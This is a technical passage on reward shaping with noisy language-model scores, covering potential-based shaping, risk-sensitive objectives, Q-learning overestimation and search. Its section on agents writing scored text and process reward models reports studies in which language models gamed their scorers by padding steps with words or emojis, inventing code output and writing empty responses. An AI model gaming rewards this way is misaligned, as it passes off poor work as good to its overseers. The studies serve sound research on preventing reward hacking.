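Some programs end a run when the model rates the current state highly, for example by taking a yes from a yes-or-no judge to mean the task is finished. An agent that can end its own runs may also learn to end them at highly rated states. Whether it benefits depends on how the program treats the last state's score.

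Suppose the judge returns yes 30% of the time in every state, a run ends the first time the judge returns yes on arrival in a state, and there is no discounting. The table shows the average shaping total without the −D₀ term.

| Treatment of the last state | Fresh draw | One draw per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its arrival score and subtract nothing | +0.30 | +1.00 |
| Replace its arrival score with zero | −0.70 | 0 |
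| Keep its arrival score and subtract a departure score | 0 | 0 |

Before the first yes, the agent makes an average of 7/3 visits with an arrival score of 0. With fresh draws, departing from each of these visits subtracts an average of 0.3, for a total of 0.7. The final yes adds 1, which leaves 0.30, the mean score of the last state. Waiting for a yes therefore gains nothing beyond the departure score that the program failed to subtract. With one draw per visit, waiting subtracts nothing, so the agent keeps the whole 1.

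The second row follows the first section's rule for final states. With fresh draws, that rule is not enough when the ending depends on the score. It removes the one high arrival score but still subtracts a departure score for every earlier visit, when the arrival scores were low, so the agent is penalized for finishing this way. Subtracting an ordinary departure score, instead of removing the arrival score, corrects this. The program can also make a separate call to decide whether the run should end, and keep that answer out of the reward.

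*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) gives a general condition that covers such cases. The potentials may depend on anything, including the agent's history, and the optimal policies stay the same if the average of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ does not depend on the action at step t, where N is the last step.

### Agents that write the text being scored

A language model that is learning to reason writes the text that the scorer reads, so it can find wordings that earn high scores. This does no harm in potential-based shaping as long as a wording raises the arrival and departure scores equally. But many systems add the scores directly to the reward and never subtract them, and most of the evidence comes from those systems.

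Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, separate errors that a model can influence from errors that it cannot. They trained two language models on arithmetic, using an answer checker with different kinds of errors. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final accuracy. The results were worse when the checker accepted any answer containing a certain word. Accuracy stopped improving too early when the word was "Certainly", and fell almost to zero when it was "python", because the model began to write code and make up the code's output. The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes, since a model can learn to trigger an error that is rare at first.

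*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in a task where a model explains access-control decisions by naming the factors behind them. The researchers could compute the true quality of every explanation, which was 0.731 before training and averaged 0.871 after training on the exact score. When the model was trained with one faulty checker that did not penalise irrelevant factors, it learned to name eight factors where three mattered. True quality fell to 0.667, while the checker's score was 0.940. In ten runs on a second implementation, the damage occurred every time but was much smaller, between 0.02 and 0.10.

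In that experiment, when the checker randomly misread each factor with a probability of 15%, true quality ended below where it started, at 0.678 and 0.648 in two runs. The misreadings also lowered the average reward, so these runs don't cleanly test noise that averages zero.

### Scores for individual reasoning steps

Process reward models are language models trained to rate each step of a chain of reasoning. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added such ratings to the reward for a correct answer while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The model learned to add steps that contributed nothing, some just a single word or an emoji, and one response received a return of 146. Accuracy was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training with the correctness reward alone. With the ratings added, it fell to 11.2%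 after the first pass through the data.

The way a program combines the ratings determines which kind of text gets a high reward. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, used roughly the lowest rating in a response instead of the sum, so extra steps could not raise the reward. With a rating model trained on human labels, the language models learned to write empty or extremely short responses, which still scored about 0.65. Rewarding correct answers on 10% of the data did not prevent this. A rating model trained without labels was harder to exploit, but one of the three language models learned to write a single correct opening step and stop, which received ratings of 0.94 to 0.99.

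*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) measures how often directly added step scores favour the wrong response. It uses a dataset from *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) with 84,098 chains of reasoning for 5,750 exam questions from many subjects. One language model wrote the chains, and a larger one, given the correct answers, looked for the first bad step in each. The dataset labels the steps before the bad one +1 and the bad step −1, and omits all later steps. Zeng and colleagues manually checked chains for 30 questions and estimate that about 75% of the chains have correct labels.

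Adding up such labels favours longer chains. A chain with eight good steps, one bad step and a wrong answer earns 8 − 1 = 7, while a chain with four good steps and a right answer earns 4 + 1 = 5.

For each question, Forbes and colleagues found the highest total of step scores and answer reward among the chains, then checked which chains reached it. The table gives percentages of all chains.

| Treatment of the step scores | Right answer, highest total | Right answer, lower total | Wrong answer, highest total | Wrong answer, lower total |
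|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added directly | 7.4 | 44.8 | 3.2 | 44.6 |
| Delta | 51.6 | 0.6 | 13.5 | 34.2 |
| GRM: run average subtracted | 52.2 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 |
| ADOPS | 52.2 | 0 | 0 | 47.8 |

When the scores were added directly, three in ten of the top-scoring chains gave a wrong answer. The 44.8% of chains with right answers but lower totals are less of a concern, because many may have scored below a longer chain that was also right. The test compares recorded chains without training a model, so it measures the incentive to exploit the scores, not how quickly a model would learn to exploit them.

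Gao and colleagues proposed Delta as a remedy. It rewards each step with its rating minus the next step's rating, and drops the last step's rating. The sum telescopes to the first step's rating, so padding no longer increases the total reward. In their experiment, this brought accuracy back to 30.7%. But the model writes the first step itself, whereas the score that remains in potential-based shaping belongs to the starting state, which the model does not choose. Under Delta, a wrong answer after a good first step earns 1, while a right answer after a bad first step earns −1 + 1 = 0.

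Some of the 13.5% in the table may come from questions that no recorded chain answered correctly. A wrong chain can earn at most 1 under Delta, so it cannot have the highest total if a longer chain with a good first step gave the right answer.

### Subtracting a run's scores from its reward

The two remedies that removed all the errors in the table come from earlier work on curiosity bonuses, which reward an agent for exploring. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) add the bonuses during a run and subtract them all at the last step, adjusted for discounting. At step t, the remaining shaping therefore equals minus the bonuses already added, with the same adjustment. The agent's next action cannot change that amount if no bonus depends on actions taken after the step at which it is added. They call bonuses that meet this condition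 future-agnostic.

A rating drawn when the agent finishes a step meets the condition, because the agent's later actions can't change that rating. If a judge rates step three after reading the whole response, the condition fails because later steps can affect the rating.

Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), from the second 2024 paper, allows other schedules for the subtraction. The program can subtract each bonus all at once or in parts, as long as it subtracts the whole bonus exactly once and never before giving it. Late subtractions can be very large. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 500 steps takes a subtraction of 152.

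For language models, Forbes and colleagues (2026) set γ = 1 and subtract the run's average score from every step. If the four steps of a response score 1, 1, 1 and −1, the average is 0.5 and the adjusted scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. Subtracting the average makes any list of numbers add up to zero, so the shaping cancels on every run, even if the scores are biased or the agent can predict them. It would not cancel with discounting. At γ = 0.9, the same adjusted scores add up to 0.26.

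The average includes later steps, so this version drops part of the 2024 condition. The ranking of policies by total return is still preserved, but the choice of learning algorithm now matters. REINFORCE, as described earlier, credits each action only with rewards from its own step onward. This is justified when an action cannot change earlier rewards, but here an action can change them by changing the average.

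Suppose a model has written three steps that scored 0.4 each. It can either write one more step that scores 1 and give the right answer, or add 15 padding steps that score 1 each and give a wrong answer.

| | One more step, right answer | 15 padding steps, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Run average | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Adjusted scores from the fourth step on | 0.45 | 15 × 0.10 = 1.50 |
| Answer reward | 1 | 0 |
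| Return from the fourth step on | 1.45 | 1.50 |
| Return of the whole run | 1 | 0 |

Padding has the higher return when rewards are counted from the fourth step. An algorithm that credits every step with the whole run's return avoids this error, but its adjusted scores always add up to zero and so give no guidance. Subtracting the total at the end, as in the 2024 method, is safe for both kinds of algorithm because it doesn't change the rewards already given.

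The other remedy, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), changes a bonus only where the bonus would alter which actions are best. Forbes, Wang and colleagues introduced it in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) after testing the earlier methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards. They found that the earlier methods preserved the optimal policies but slowed learning so much that none did better than an ordinary exploration bonus. ADOPS did better than that bonus, and it does not need bonuses to be future-agnostic.

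The 2026 version for language models compares complete responses to the same question. It raises the step scores of every correct response to match the highest-scoring correct one, and lowers a wrong response's total to just below that of the correct ones. If the best correct response has step scores totalling 5, every correct response receives 6, and a wrong response with step scores totalling 7 receives slightly less than 6. This preserves the optimal policies, but the margin can be so small that a model has little incentive to give up a high-scoring wrong response.

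## When the objective depends on risk

Fresh draws of the potential give a policy's shaped return the right average but a wider spread than its task return. The wider spread matters to an agent that tries to avoid bad outcomes, because the scorer's noise makes low shaped returns more common. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) points out that random rewards are themselves a risk for such an agent, so a designer cannot replace them with their means.

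Designers want risk-sensitive agents when rare failures are serious. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga et al., 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that shortens its average journey by accepting a small chance of collision.

### Three measures of risk

Exponential utility gives extra weight to low returns. For a random return X and a risk aversion b above zero, it is

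U(X) = −(1/b) ln(average of e^(−bX)).

The logarithm converts the result back into units of return, so a guaranteed return of 0.7 has a utility of 0.7. As b approaches zero, the utility approaches the mean. If X is normally distributed, the utility equals the mean minus b/2 times the variance.

The second measure, mean minus variance, subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean for every distribution. It can rank an option below another that never pays more. With a multiple of one half, a gamble that pays 0 or 5 with equal probability scores 2.5 − 3.125 = −0.625, while a guaranteed payoff of 0 scores 0.

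Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at the 10% level is the average return over the worst tenth of runs. For a normally distributed return, this is the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations.

### Where the ranking survives

Suppose the noise Z in the shaped return has the same distribution for every policy and is independent of the task return X. The average of e^(−b(X+Z)) is then the average of e^(−bX) times the average of e^(−bZ), so

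U(X + Z) = U(X) + U(Z).

The last term is the same for every policy, so exponential utility ranks the policies as it did without noise. Mean minus variance does too, because the variances of independent quantities add.

Fresh draws meet this condition if every run passes through the same number of scored states, all scores are equally noisy and the draws are independent. In the two-route example, scores with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1 in both states lower the exponential utility of each route by 0.008 at b = 1, and Left still leads by 0.09.

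Few other measures have this property. In *Monotone Additive Statistics*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) proved that the only measures that add up over independent quantities and never fall when the outcomes improve are exponential utilities, their limits (the mean, the worst possible outcome and the best possible outcome) and weighted averages of these. Mean minus variance is additive but can fall when the outcomes improve, as the gamble on 0 or 5 shows. CVaR at 10% is not additive.

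### States with noisier scores

If some states have noisier scores than others, even exponential utility can change the ranking of policies. A visit at step t adds noise γᵗ(Aₜ − Dₜ), with variance 2γ²ᵗσ² if the draws are independent. If the noise is also normal, the agent behaves as if each visit carried a penalty of bγ²ᵗσ². It therefore avoids states that the model scores inconsistently, even good ones.

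The next table gives the value of each route in the two-route example at b = 1, ignoring the limits of the scoring scale. The start keeps its fixed score of 0.2.

| σ on the left | σ on the right | Exponential utility: left | Exponential utility: right | CVaR at 10%: left | CVaR at 10%: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
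| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.61 | −0.42 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the left route's noise has a variance of 0.81 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.405. Subtracting half of that from the route's mean of 0.70 leaves about 0.50, so the agent goes right. With CVaR, much less noise reverses the choice, because the penalty grows with the standard deviation instead of the variance. A difference of just over 0.04 between the two values of σ is enough to reverse it.

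Scores between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.3 can't have a standard deviation of 0.5, but a yes-or-no judge's scores come close. Suppose the judge answers yes 30% of the time in the left state and always answers yes in the right state. The exponential utility is then 0.53 for the left route and 0.61 for the right, so the agent takes the worse route because the judge's answers about the better one vary.

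### Routes with more scored states

Equally noisy scores can also change the ranking when some routes pass through more states than others. With γ = 1, b = 1 and σ = 0.3, each visit to an intermediate state lowers the route's utility by 0.09. A route worth 1.0 with 2 intermediate states then has a utility of 1.0 − 0.18 = 0.82, while a route worth 1.1 with 20 intermediate states has a utility of 1.1 − 1.80 = −0.70. These figures leave out the start state's score, which lowers both utilities equally.

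The shorter route ranks higher whenever σ is above about 0.075. At σ = 0.3, the program would have to average at least 17 answers per score to restore the correct order.

Discounting reduces the penalty for later visits, but may not reduce it enough to make a distant goal worth reaching. At γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, a reward of 1 at a goal 100 steps away is worth 0.37 after discounting, while the penalties on the way there total about 0.43. An agent with b = 1 would therefore prefer to end the run immediately for a reward of 0. A negative average gap has the same effect, but every average gap here is zero.

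### Identical noise under conditional value at risk

CVaR can reverse a choice even when both options receive the same noise. Suppose one option always returns 0, and the other is a gamble that returns −1 with probability 0.05 and 0.2 otherwise. The worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes is half −1 and half 0.2, so its CVaR at 10% is −0.4 and the certain 0 is better.

If independent noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is added to both options, the certain option's CVaR becomes −1.755 and the gamble's becomes −1.702, so the gamble now ranks higher. The order changes once the noise has a standard deviation above about 0.68. Fresh draws can easily produce that much noise. At γ = 0.99, scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 add noise with a standard deviation of about 1 to the return of a long run.

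The reversal happens because, with this much noise, the worst tenth consists mostly of runs with unlucky scores. The gamble's rare loss matters less in those runs, while its higher average (0.14 against 0) raises nearly all of their returns. The noise thus weakens the caution the designer wanted from the risk measure.

*Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) proves more generally that if one option has a higher mean than another, adding some independent noise to both makes the first at least as likely as the second to exceed any given threshold. With that noise added, every risk measure that respects this kind of dominance must rank the option with the higher mean above the other. To make a bet that wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability dominate not betting, the paper's construction uses noise with a standard deviation of $3,525.

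The noise must also have thick tails, meaning that extreme values are not too rare. Bounded scores over a finite run cannot produce such noise, since the gamble would still have the lowest possible outcome. A weaker condition is enough for CVaR at 10%, because it averages over the worst tenth of runs. The theorem does not contradict the result for exponential utility, because expected exponential utility is not finite when the tails are this thick.

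### The noise that stored scores leave behind

Storing the scores removes the penalties for noisy states and long routes, because the only scoring noise left in the shaped return comes from D₀, the score of the start state. If the program rescores the start state in each run, D₀ still varies, but its distribution doesn't depend on the policy, so under exponential utility it adds the same constant for every policy.

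Under CVaR, D₀ can still reverse the agent's choice. Suppose a yes-or-no judge scores the start once per run and answers yes 10% of the time. The agent chooses between a certain return of 0 and the gamble from before. The table shows the shaped returns without discounting.

| | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Judge answers yes (D₀ = 1) | −1 | −2 or −0.8 |
| Judge answers no (D₀ = 0) | 0 | −1 or 0.2 |
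| CVaR at 10% | −1.00 | −0.95 |

The certain option's worst tenth is exactly the runs in which the judge answered yes. The gamble's worst tenth includes some runs at −2 and −1, but half of it is at −0.8, so the gamble scores better.

Giving the first state of every run the same constant score prevents this. Subtracting a constant from every return lowers CVaR by that constant, a property Muni and colleagues use to make all the rewards in a task negative without changing its best policy. The constant score also helps when runs begin in different states. Without it, shaping can shift the return by a different amount for each starting state, even if the potential never changes, and CVaR over all runs then combines returns with different shifts.

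All this assumes that the designer applies the risk measure once, to the return of the whole run. Some methods instead apply it at every step, to the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out that this compounds the risk of poor outcomes from step to step.

Risk measures applied at each step can also undo the cancellation. If the program draws one score per visit but the agent's state does not include it, the measure penalizes a possible low arrival score in the first step and a possible high departure score in the second, although the two are the same number. In the two-route example with σ = 0.1 on the left and 0.05 on the right, applying CVaR at 10% in each step gives 0.38 for left and 0.45 for right. Including the stored score in the agent's state restores the cancellation, and a score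 that never changes between visits adds no noise.

### Learning a distribution is not optimising risk

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns for each action instead of only the average. An agent can use these estimates to choose the action with the highest CVaR, but in general this does not optimise CVaR over whole runs.

*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a two-step task. At each step, the agent can accept a guaranteed −5 or take a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise. The worst tenth of the gamble's outcomes averages −10 (its CVaR at the 10% level), so the agent accepts −5 at the second step. Knowing this, it also accepts −5 at the first step, for a total of −10. But gambling twice gives 200, 90 or −20 with probabilities of 0.81, 0.18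 and 0.01, and the worst tenth of those outcomes averages 79 (the paper prints 7.9, which omits the division by 0.1).

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that, for tasks of fixed length without discounting, the mean, exponential utilities and equivalent objectives are the only continuous measures that can be optimised exactly by working backwards from the last step. This holds even when the full distribution of returns is known, so better estimates of it would not help. With discounting, exponential utility requires a different risk aversion at each step, so the best action in a state can depend on the time step. They add that choosing actions by CVaR sometimes improves the average return in practice, perhaps because it changes how the agent explores.

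To optimise CVaR over whole runs, the agent needs to know how much reward it has already collected. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a running total, which they call stock, to the agent's state. The stock is the reward so far plus a chosen starting amount, rescaled to offset discounting. The agent can then choose its action from the current state and stock alone.

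Shaping can corrupt this total. With fresh draws, the total includes all past score gaps, so after a few lucky scores the agent may act as if it had earned a safety margin. With stored scores, it still includes the current state's score, which the program will subtract at the next step. The total should therefore count only task rewards, which the program can record before it adds the shaping terms. Calculating the risk measure from these rewards would also remove the effect of D₀.

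### Shaping and reward noise in risk-sensitive methods

Muni and colleagues use a running total to give an agent feedback at every step when the objective is CVaR. Their method relies on a standard formula: CVaR at level α is the highest value, over all numbers z, of

−z + (1/α) × average of min(0, X + z).

For a fixed z, the agent must maximise the average of min(0, X + z), which measures how far the return X falls short of −z. An earlier method by Bäuerle and Ott gives the agent min(0, X + z) as a reward only at the end of the run. Muni and colleagues start a running total at z, update it to z′ = (r + z)/γ after each reward r, and give the agent min(0, r + z) − min(0, z) at every step.

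This reward redistribution has exactly the potential-based form. Since r + z = γz′, the payment equals γΦ(z′) − Φ(z) with Φ(z) = min(0, z). In ordinary shaping, the potential at the end of a run must not influence the agent, but here it is the objective, because the discounted total z approaches X plus the starting value of z. In the paper's example, γ is 0.5, z starts at 0 and the rewards are 1, −3 and 1. The payments are 0, −1 and 1, with a discounted sum of −0.25. This equals min(0, X), since the task return X is 1 − 1.5 + 0.25 = −0.25.

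The experiments tested the method on a small grid where a simulated robot loses 1 point for each step and 10 for entering a crater. As α decreased, the robot switched to a longer, safer route and entered fewer craters. At low values of α, its CVaR was better than that of a robot trained for the average return. The potential is a fixed function of the running total, so it has no sampling noise. The experiments also used tables of values instead of neural networks.

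*A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shapes the reward by penalizing the agent for positive costs during the run without rewarding it for negative ones. At the end of the run, the agent receives the risk measure as its reward. These one-sided penalties don't necessarily cancel, so the theorem for potential-based shaping doesn't cover them.

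The choice of risk measure determines which randomness the agent avoids. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a task in which a policy with truly random rewards has lower return variance than one whose rewards depend only on the state. An agent that penalises variance heavily enough would choose the noisy policy. The paper proposes penalising only the part of the reward that the agent could not have predicted. This would not protect an agent from resampled scores, because the agent cannot predict the differences between fresh draws, so they would be penalised in full.

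Some methods for training language models penalise uncertain rewards. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) treats a reward model's score as the true reward plus normal noise. It defines risk as the probability that training fails to improve on the original model under the true reward. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) develops a similar method that accounts for the variance of the reward estimates.

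This caution makes sense when an uncertain score is the only evidence of whether an answer is good. A potential is different because a state's score is not evidence of the task's reward. If a designer applied such a penalty to shaped rewards, the agent would avoid states merely because the language model's scores for them varied between samples.

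## When the algorithm takes a maximum over noisy values

An agent whose only objective is average return can still misestimate it when it learns from noisy scores. The equal-means proof takes the maximum over true action values, which contain no noise. A learning agent has only estimates of those values, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

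Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher of the two is +0.1 in three cases out of four, so it averages +0.05.

The highest estimate is never below the estimate for the truly best action, so its average is at least that action's true value. That average is strictly greater if another action's estimate is sometimes higher. For equally good actions whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the highest estimate exceeds their true value by 0.56σ on average for two actions, 1.03σ for four and 1.54σ for ten.

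This matters for Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it moves Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where α is the step size. The maximum passes any overestimate at s′ back to s, and from there to earlier states.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this overestimation as a main reason Q-learning failed with neural networks and similar approximators. They considered errors distributed uniformly between −ε and ε, which cause an overestimate of up to γε(m − 1)/(m + 1) with m actions. Van Hasselt showed in *Double Q-learning* (2010) that random rewards cause the same problem even when the agent stores every value in an exact table. He linked it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner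 is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

Taking the maximum can overestimate the value even when the errors are not independent or random. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver proved in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) that if m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero with a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

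### Ten exits on the right-hand route

A variant of the two-route example has ten exits from the right-hand state, each of which ends the run with a reward of 0.9. The extra exits don't improve the right-hand route, so the left one is still better by 0.09. The language model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the agent has tried each exit once.

The shaped reward for an exit, 0.9 minus the departure score, averages 0.10. The highest of the ten estimates averages 0.10 + 0.154 = 0.254. Discounted to the start, this overestimate of 0.154 adds 0.9 × 0.154 = 0.139, so going right appears to be worth 0.61 + 0.139 = 0.749, against 0.70 for going left. If the agent's other estimates are accurate, it prefers right 82% of the time, compared with 16% if there were only one exit. Four exits are enough for the average error to exceed the true difference of 0.09.

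An overestimate does no harm if it is the same everywhere. If the left-hand state also had ten equally noisy exits, both routes would gain 0.139 and the left route would stay ahead on average. The agent goes wrong here because only one route offers many noisy choices.

Drawing one score per visit does not prevent this, because the agent tries the ten exits on ten different visits and the program subtracts a different score each time. A score that stays the same across visits lowers all ten estimates equally, so their ranking does not change.

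With such a fixed potential, a designer can drop the shaping terms. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a Q-learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its estimates. Given the same experience, both make identical updates. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided their choices depend only on differences between values. A tabular learner could therefore query the language model once per state, use the answer as the starting estimate for every action there, and never add the scorer's noise to a reward.

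### Where the averaging happens

More data removes the overestimate only if the algorithm averages the noise before it takes the maximum. The next table shows how much the algorithm overvalues the right-hand route, measured at the start. When this figure exceeds 0.09, the right-hand route has the higher estimated value on average. The column for a fixed step size uses the first draw as the initial estimate.

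| Draws per exit | Average each exit, then take the maximum | Same, with step size fixed at 0.1 | Take the maximum of fresh scores, then average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.061 | 0.139 |
| 100 | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.139 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.139 |

If step sizes shrink so that the nth update of an estimate has step size 1/n, the estimate for an exit is the average of all its rewards, and the noise averages out. Q-learning with a table converges to the correct values if it tries every action in every state infinitely often, the rewards have finite variance, and the step sizes have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite sum. Independent fresh draws meet the condition on rewards, so the estimates converge to Q(s, a) − m(s) and policy invariance holds in the limit.

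Q-learning can need a very large number of updates to get close to its limit. Van Hasselt tested it on roulette with 170 possible bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents per dollar on average, and an option to walk away, which pays nothing. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning with step sizes of 1/n valued every bet at more than $22. Each bet leads back to the same table, so an overestimated maximum there inflates the value of every bet, which in turn keeps the maximum too high. With a discount of 0.95, such an error shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.05), so halving it takes about a million times as many updates. Step sizes of 1/n^0.8, which shrink more slowly, brought the estimates down to about $9.60.

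With a fixed step size α, old rewards fade from the estimate as new ones arrive, and the estimate's variance never falls below σ²α/(2 − α). In the two-route example, the bias that remains at α = 0.1 is too small to change the choice. But with the yes-or-no judge, whose scores for the right-hand state have a standard deviation of 0.4, a step size slightly above 0.05 is enough to make the algorithm prefer right permanently.

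Loops increase the error because the bias enters at every step. In the looping example, where γ = 0.99, an overestimate of b in each maximum adds 99b to the apparent value of looping forever. If the agent can continue in two ways, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, b is roughly 0.018, so looping seems to be worth about 1.8, more than the 1 earned by finishing.

Neural networks also add errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues studied DQN, which combines Q-learning with a deep network, on Atari video games. Although the games were deterministic, DQN's final value estimates were well above the returns its policies earned, and in some games its game score dropped when the overestimation began. Storing a score therefore removes only the scorer's part of the bias.

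DQN also learns from a replay buffer of saved steps. If the buffer holds one noisy reward for each exit, replaying those rewards adds no new draws, and the agent stays in the first row of the table until those steps leave the buffer. Rescoring the steps at each replay would average out the noise but require more model calls.

**Scores inside a search.** A search program may rate each possible next state with a fresh, noisy language-model score and pass the highest score back as the value of the current state. Averaging many of these values gives a precise estimate of the expected maximum rather than the highest expected score, so it does not reduce the bias in the last column.

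Nothing subtracts these ratings later, so they are not shaping terms, and storing one rating per state would not remove the bias. Every search would reuse the same ratings, including those that were too high by chance.

*LLM-First Search* (2025) describes a form of Monte Carlo tree search that uses language-model ratings. When the search reaches a new state, the program prompts the model for the state's value and adds the answer to the total of every state on the path there. Each state's value is then an average over the states below it, which reduces the noise. But the search visits highly valued branches more often, so a branch whose first rating is too high by chance still gets extra visits.

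Noise also leads to bad choices within a search. If one of ten candidate states is truly better than the other nine by 0.1, and the ratings have σ = 0.1, the program picks it only 34% of the time. Averaging four ratings per candidate raises this to 67%.

A larger search compares more noisy values, so extra computation can make the results worse. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that a standard tree search became less accurate on school mathematics and a number puzzle once its search budget passed a moderate level. Overestimation would produce this pattern, but so could other faults in the search or in the network that supplies its values.

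### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

An action that looks best partly owes its place to luck. Van Hasselt's remedy is to judge the chosen action with an estimate that did not share the luck. Double Q-learning keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and handles each step as follows:

1. The agent acts, using both tables if it likes, and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
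2. The program picks one of the tables at random to update, say A.
3. It finds the action a* with the highest estimate for s′ in table A.
4. It looks up the value of a* in table B and moves A's estimate for the step towards r + γQ_B(s′, a*).

When the program picks B, the tables swap roles. Because each step updates only one table, the errors in B are unrelated to the ones that made a* look best in A. With the ten identical exits, the value from table B is right on average. In the roulette test, Double Q-learning converged much faster than Q-learning. Both methods converge to the correct values in the limit.

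The method is biased in the opposite direction when the actions differ in quality. It sometimes picks a worse action using table A, and the value it then reads from table B is correctly lower. The average is therefore at or below the value of the best action.

Suppose one exit is worth 0.1 more than each of nine others, and the noise in each table has σ = 0.1. The best exit has the highest value in table A 34% of the time, so the estimated value is too low by 0.66 × 0.1 = 0.066 on average. Ordinary Q-learning would overestimate it by 0.075.

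Underestimation can also reverse a choice. If the left-hand state has one exit worth 1.0 and nine worth 0.8, with σ = 0.2, double estimation values the state at about 0.87 instead of 1.0 before shaping. That value is worth 0.78 at the start, less than the right-hand route's 0.81.

*Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) found that replacing overestimation with underestimation does not always help. Its method takes the lowest of several estimates of each action's value, then chooses the action with the highest result. The number of estimates controls the direction and size of the bias.

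For a search with language-model ratings, the equivalent remedy is to rate all the candidates, choose the highest, rate that one again, and return only the second rating. With ten candidates, this takes eleven calls instead of ten, while averaging four ratings of each takes forty and still leaves half the bias. The second rating removes the bias from the reported value but, unlike averaging, doesn't improve the choice of candidate.

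The two ratings must have independent errors. A cache or a fixed seed would return the first rating again, and a model that always overrates a certain kind of state would overrate it twice. In Q-learning, a replay buffer that feeds the same saved reward to both tables also gives them the same noise.

Double DQN, the version for neural networks, has a similar weakness, because it chooses actions with the current network and evaluates them with an older copy of the same network, so the two are related. In experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, this method still brought the estimates much closer to the true returns and raised scores on several games. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the correction as only partial.

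### Clipping shaped rewards

Many programs clip each reward to a fixed range to keep updates stable. Like taking a maximum, clipping can change the average reward. For example, if a reward varies around 0.7, clipping can lower its high values and leave its low ones unchanged.

In the original two-route example, with one exit per state and scores fixed at 0.3 and 0.8, the four shaped rewards lie between 0.07 and 0.70, so clipping them to the range from −0.75 to 0.75 changes nothing. If the yes-or-no judge supplies the scores instead, with the same averages, leaving the left-hand state earns 1 or 0, and leaving the right-hand state earns 0.9 or −0.1. Clipping then reduces both the 1 and the 0.9 to 0.75.

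| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Average first reward | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Average second reward, unclipped | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Average second reward, clipped | 0.525 | 0.07 |
| Average shaped return, clipped | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The agent now goes right. Left loses more because the judge usually answers no there, which makes the high reward common. Using one draw per visit gives the same averages, so it does not help. A designer can avoid the problem by clipping the task reward before adding the shaping term, though this clipping may itself change the task.

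### Dividing by a group's standard deviation

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, separate the effects of subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation, the two operations GRPO applies to the rewards in a group of answers or runs. Subtracting the average only rescales an unbiased update by a constant. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, training maximises 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions.

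With noisy potentials, the division can reverse a preference between two routes. Suppose a program samples a yes or no when the agent arrives in the right-hand state but reads the judge's exact probability of yes, 0.8, when the agent leaves. Both scores average 0.8, so the equal-means condition holds. Going right returns 0.79 in 80% of runs and −0.11 in the rest, averaging 0.61. Going left always returns 0.70.

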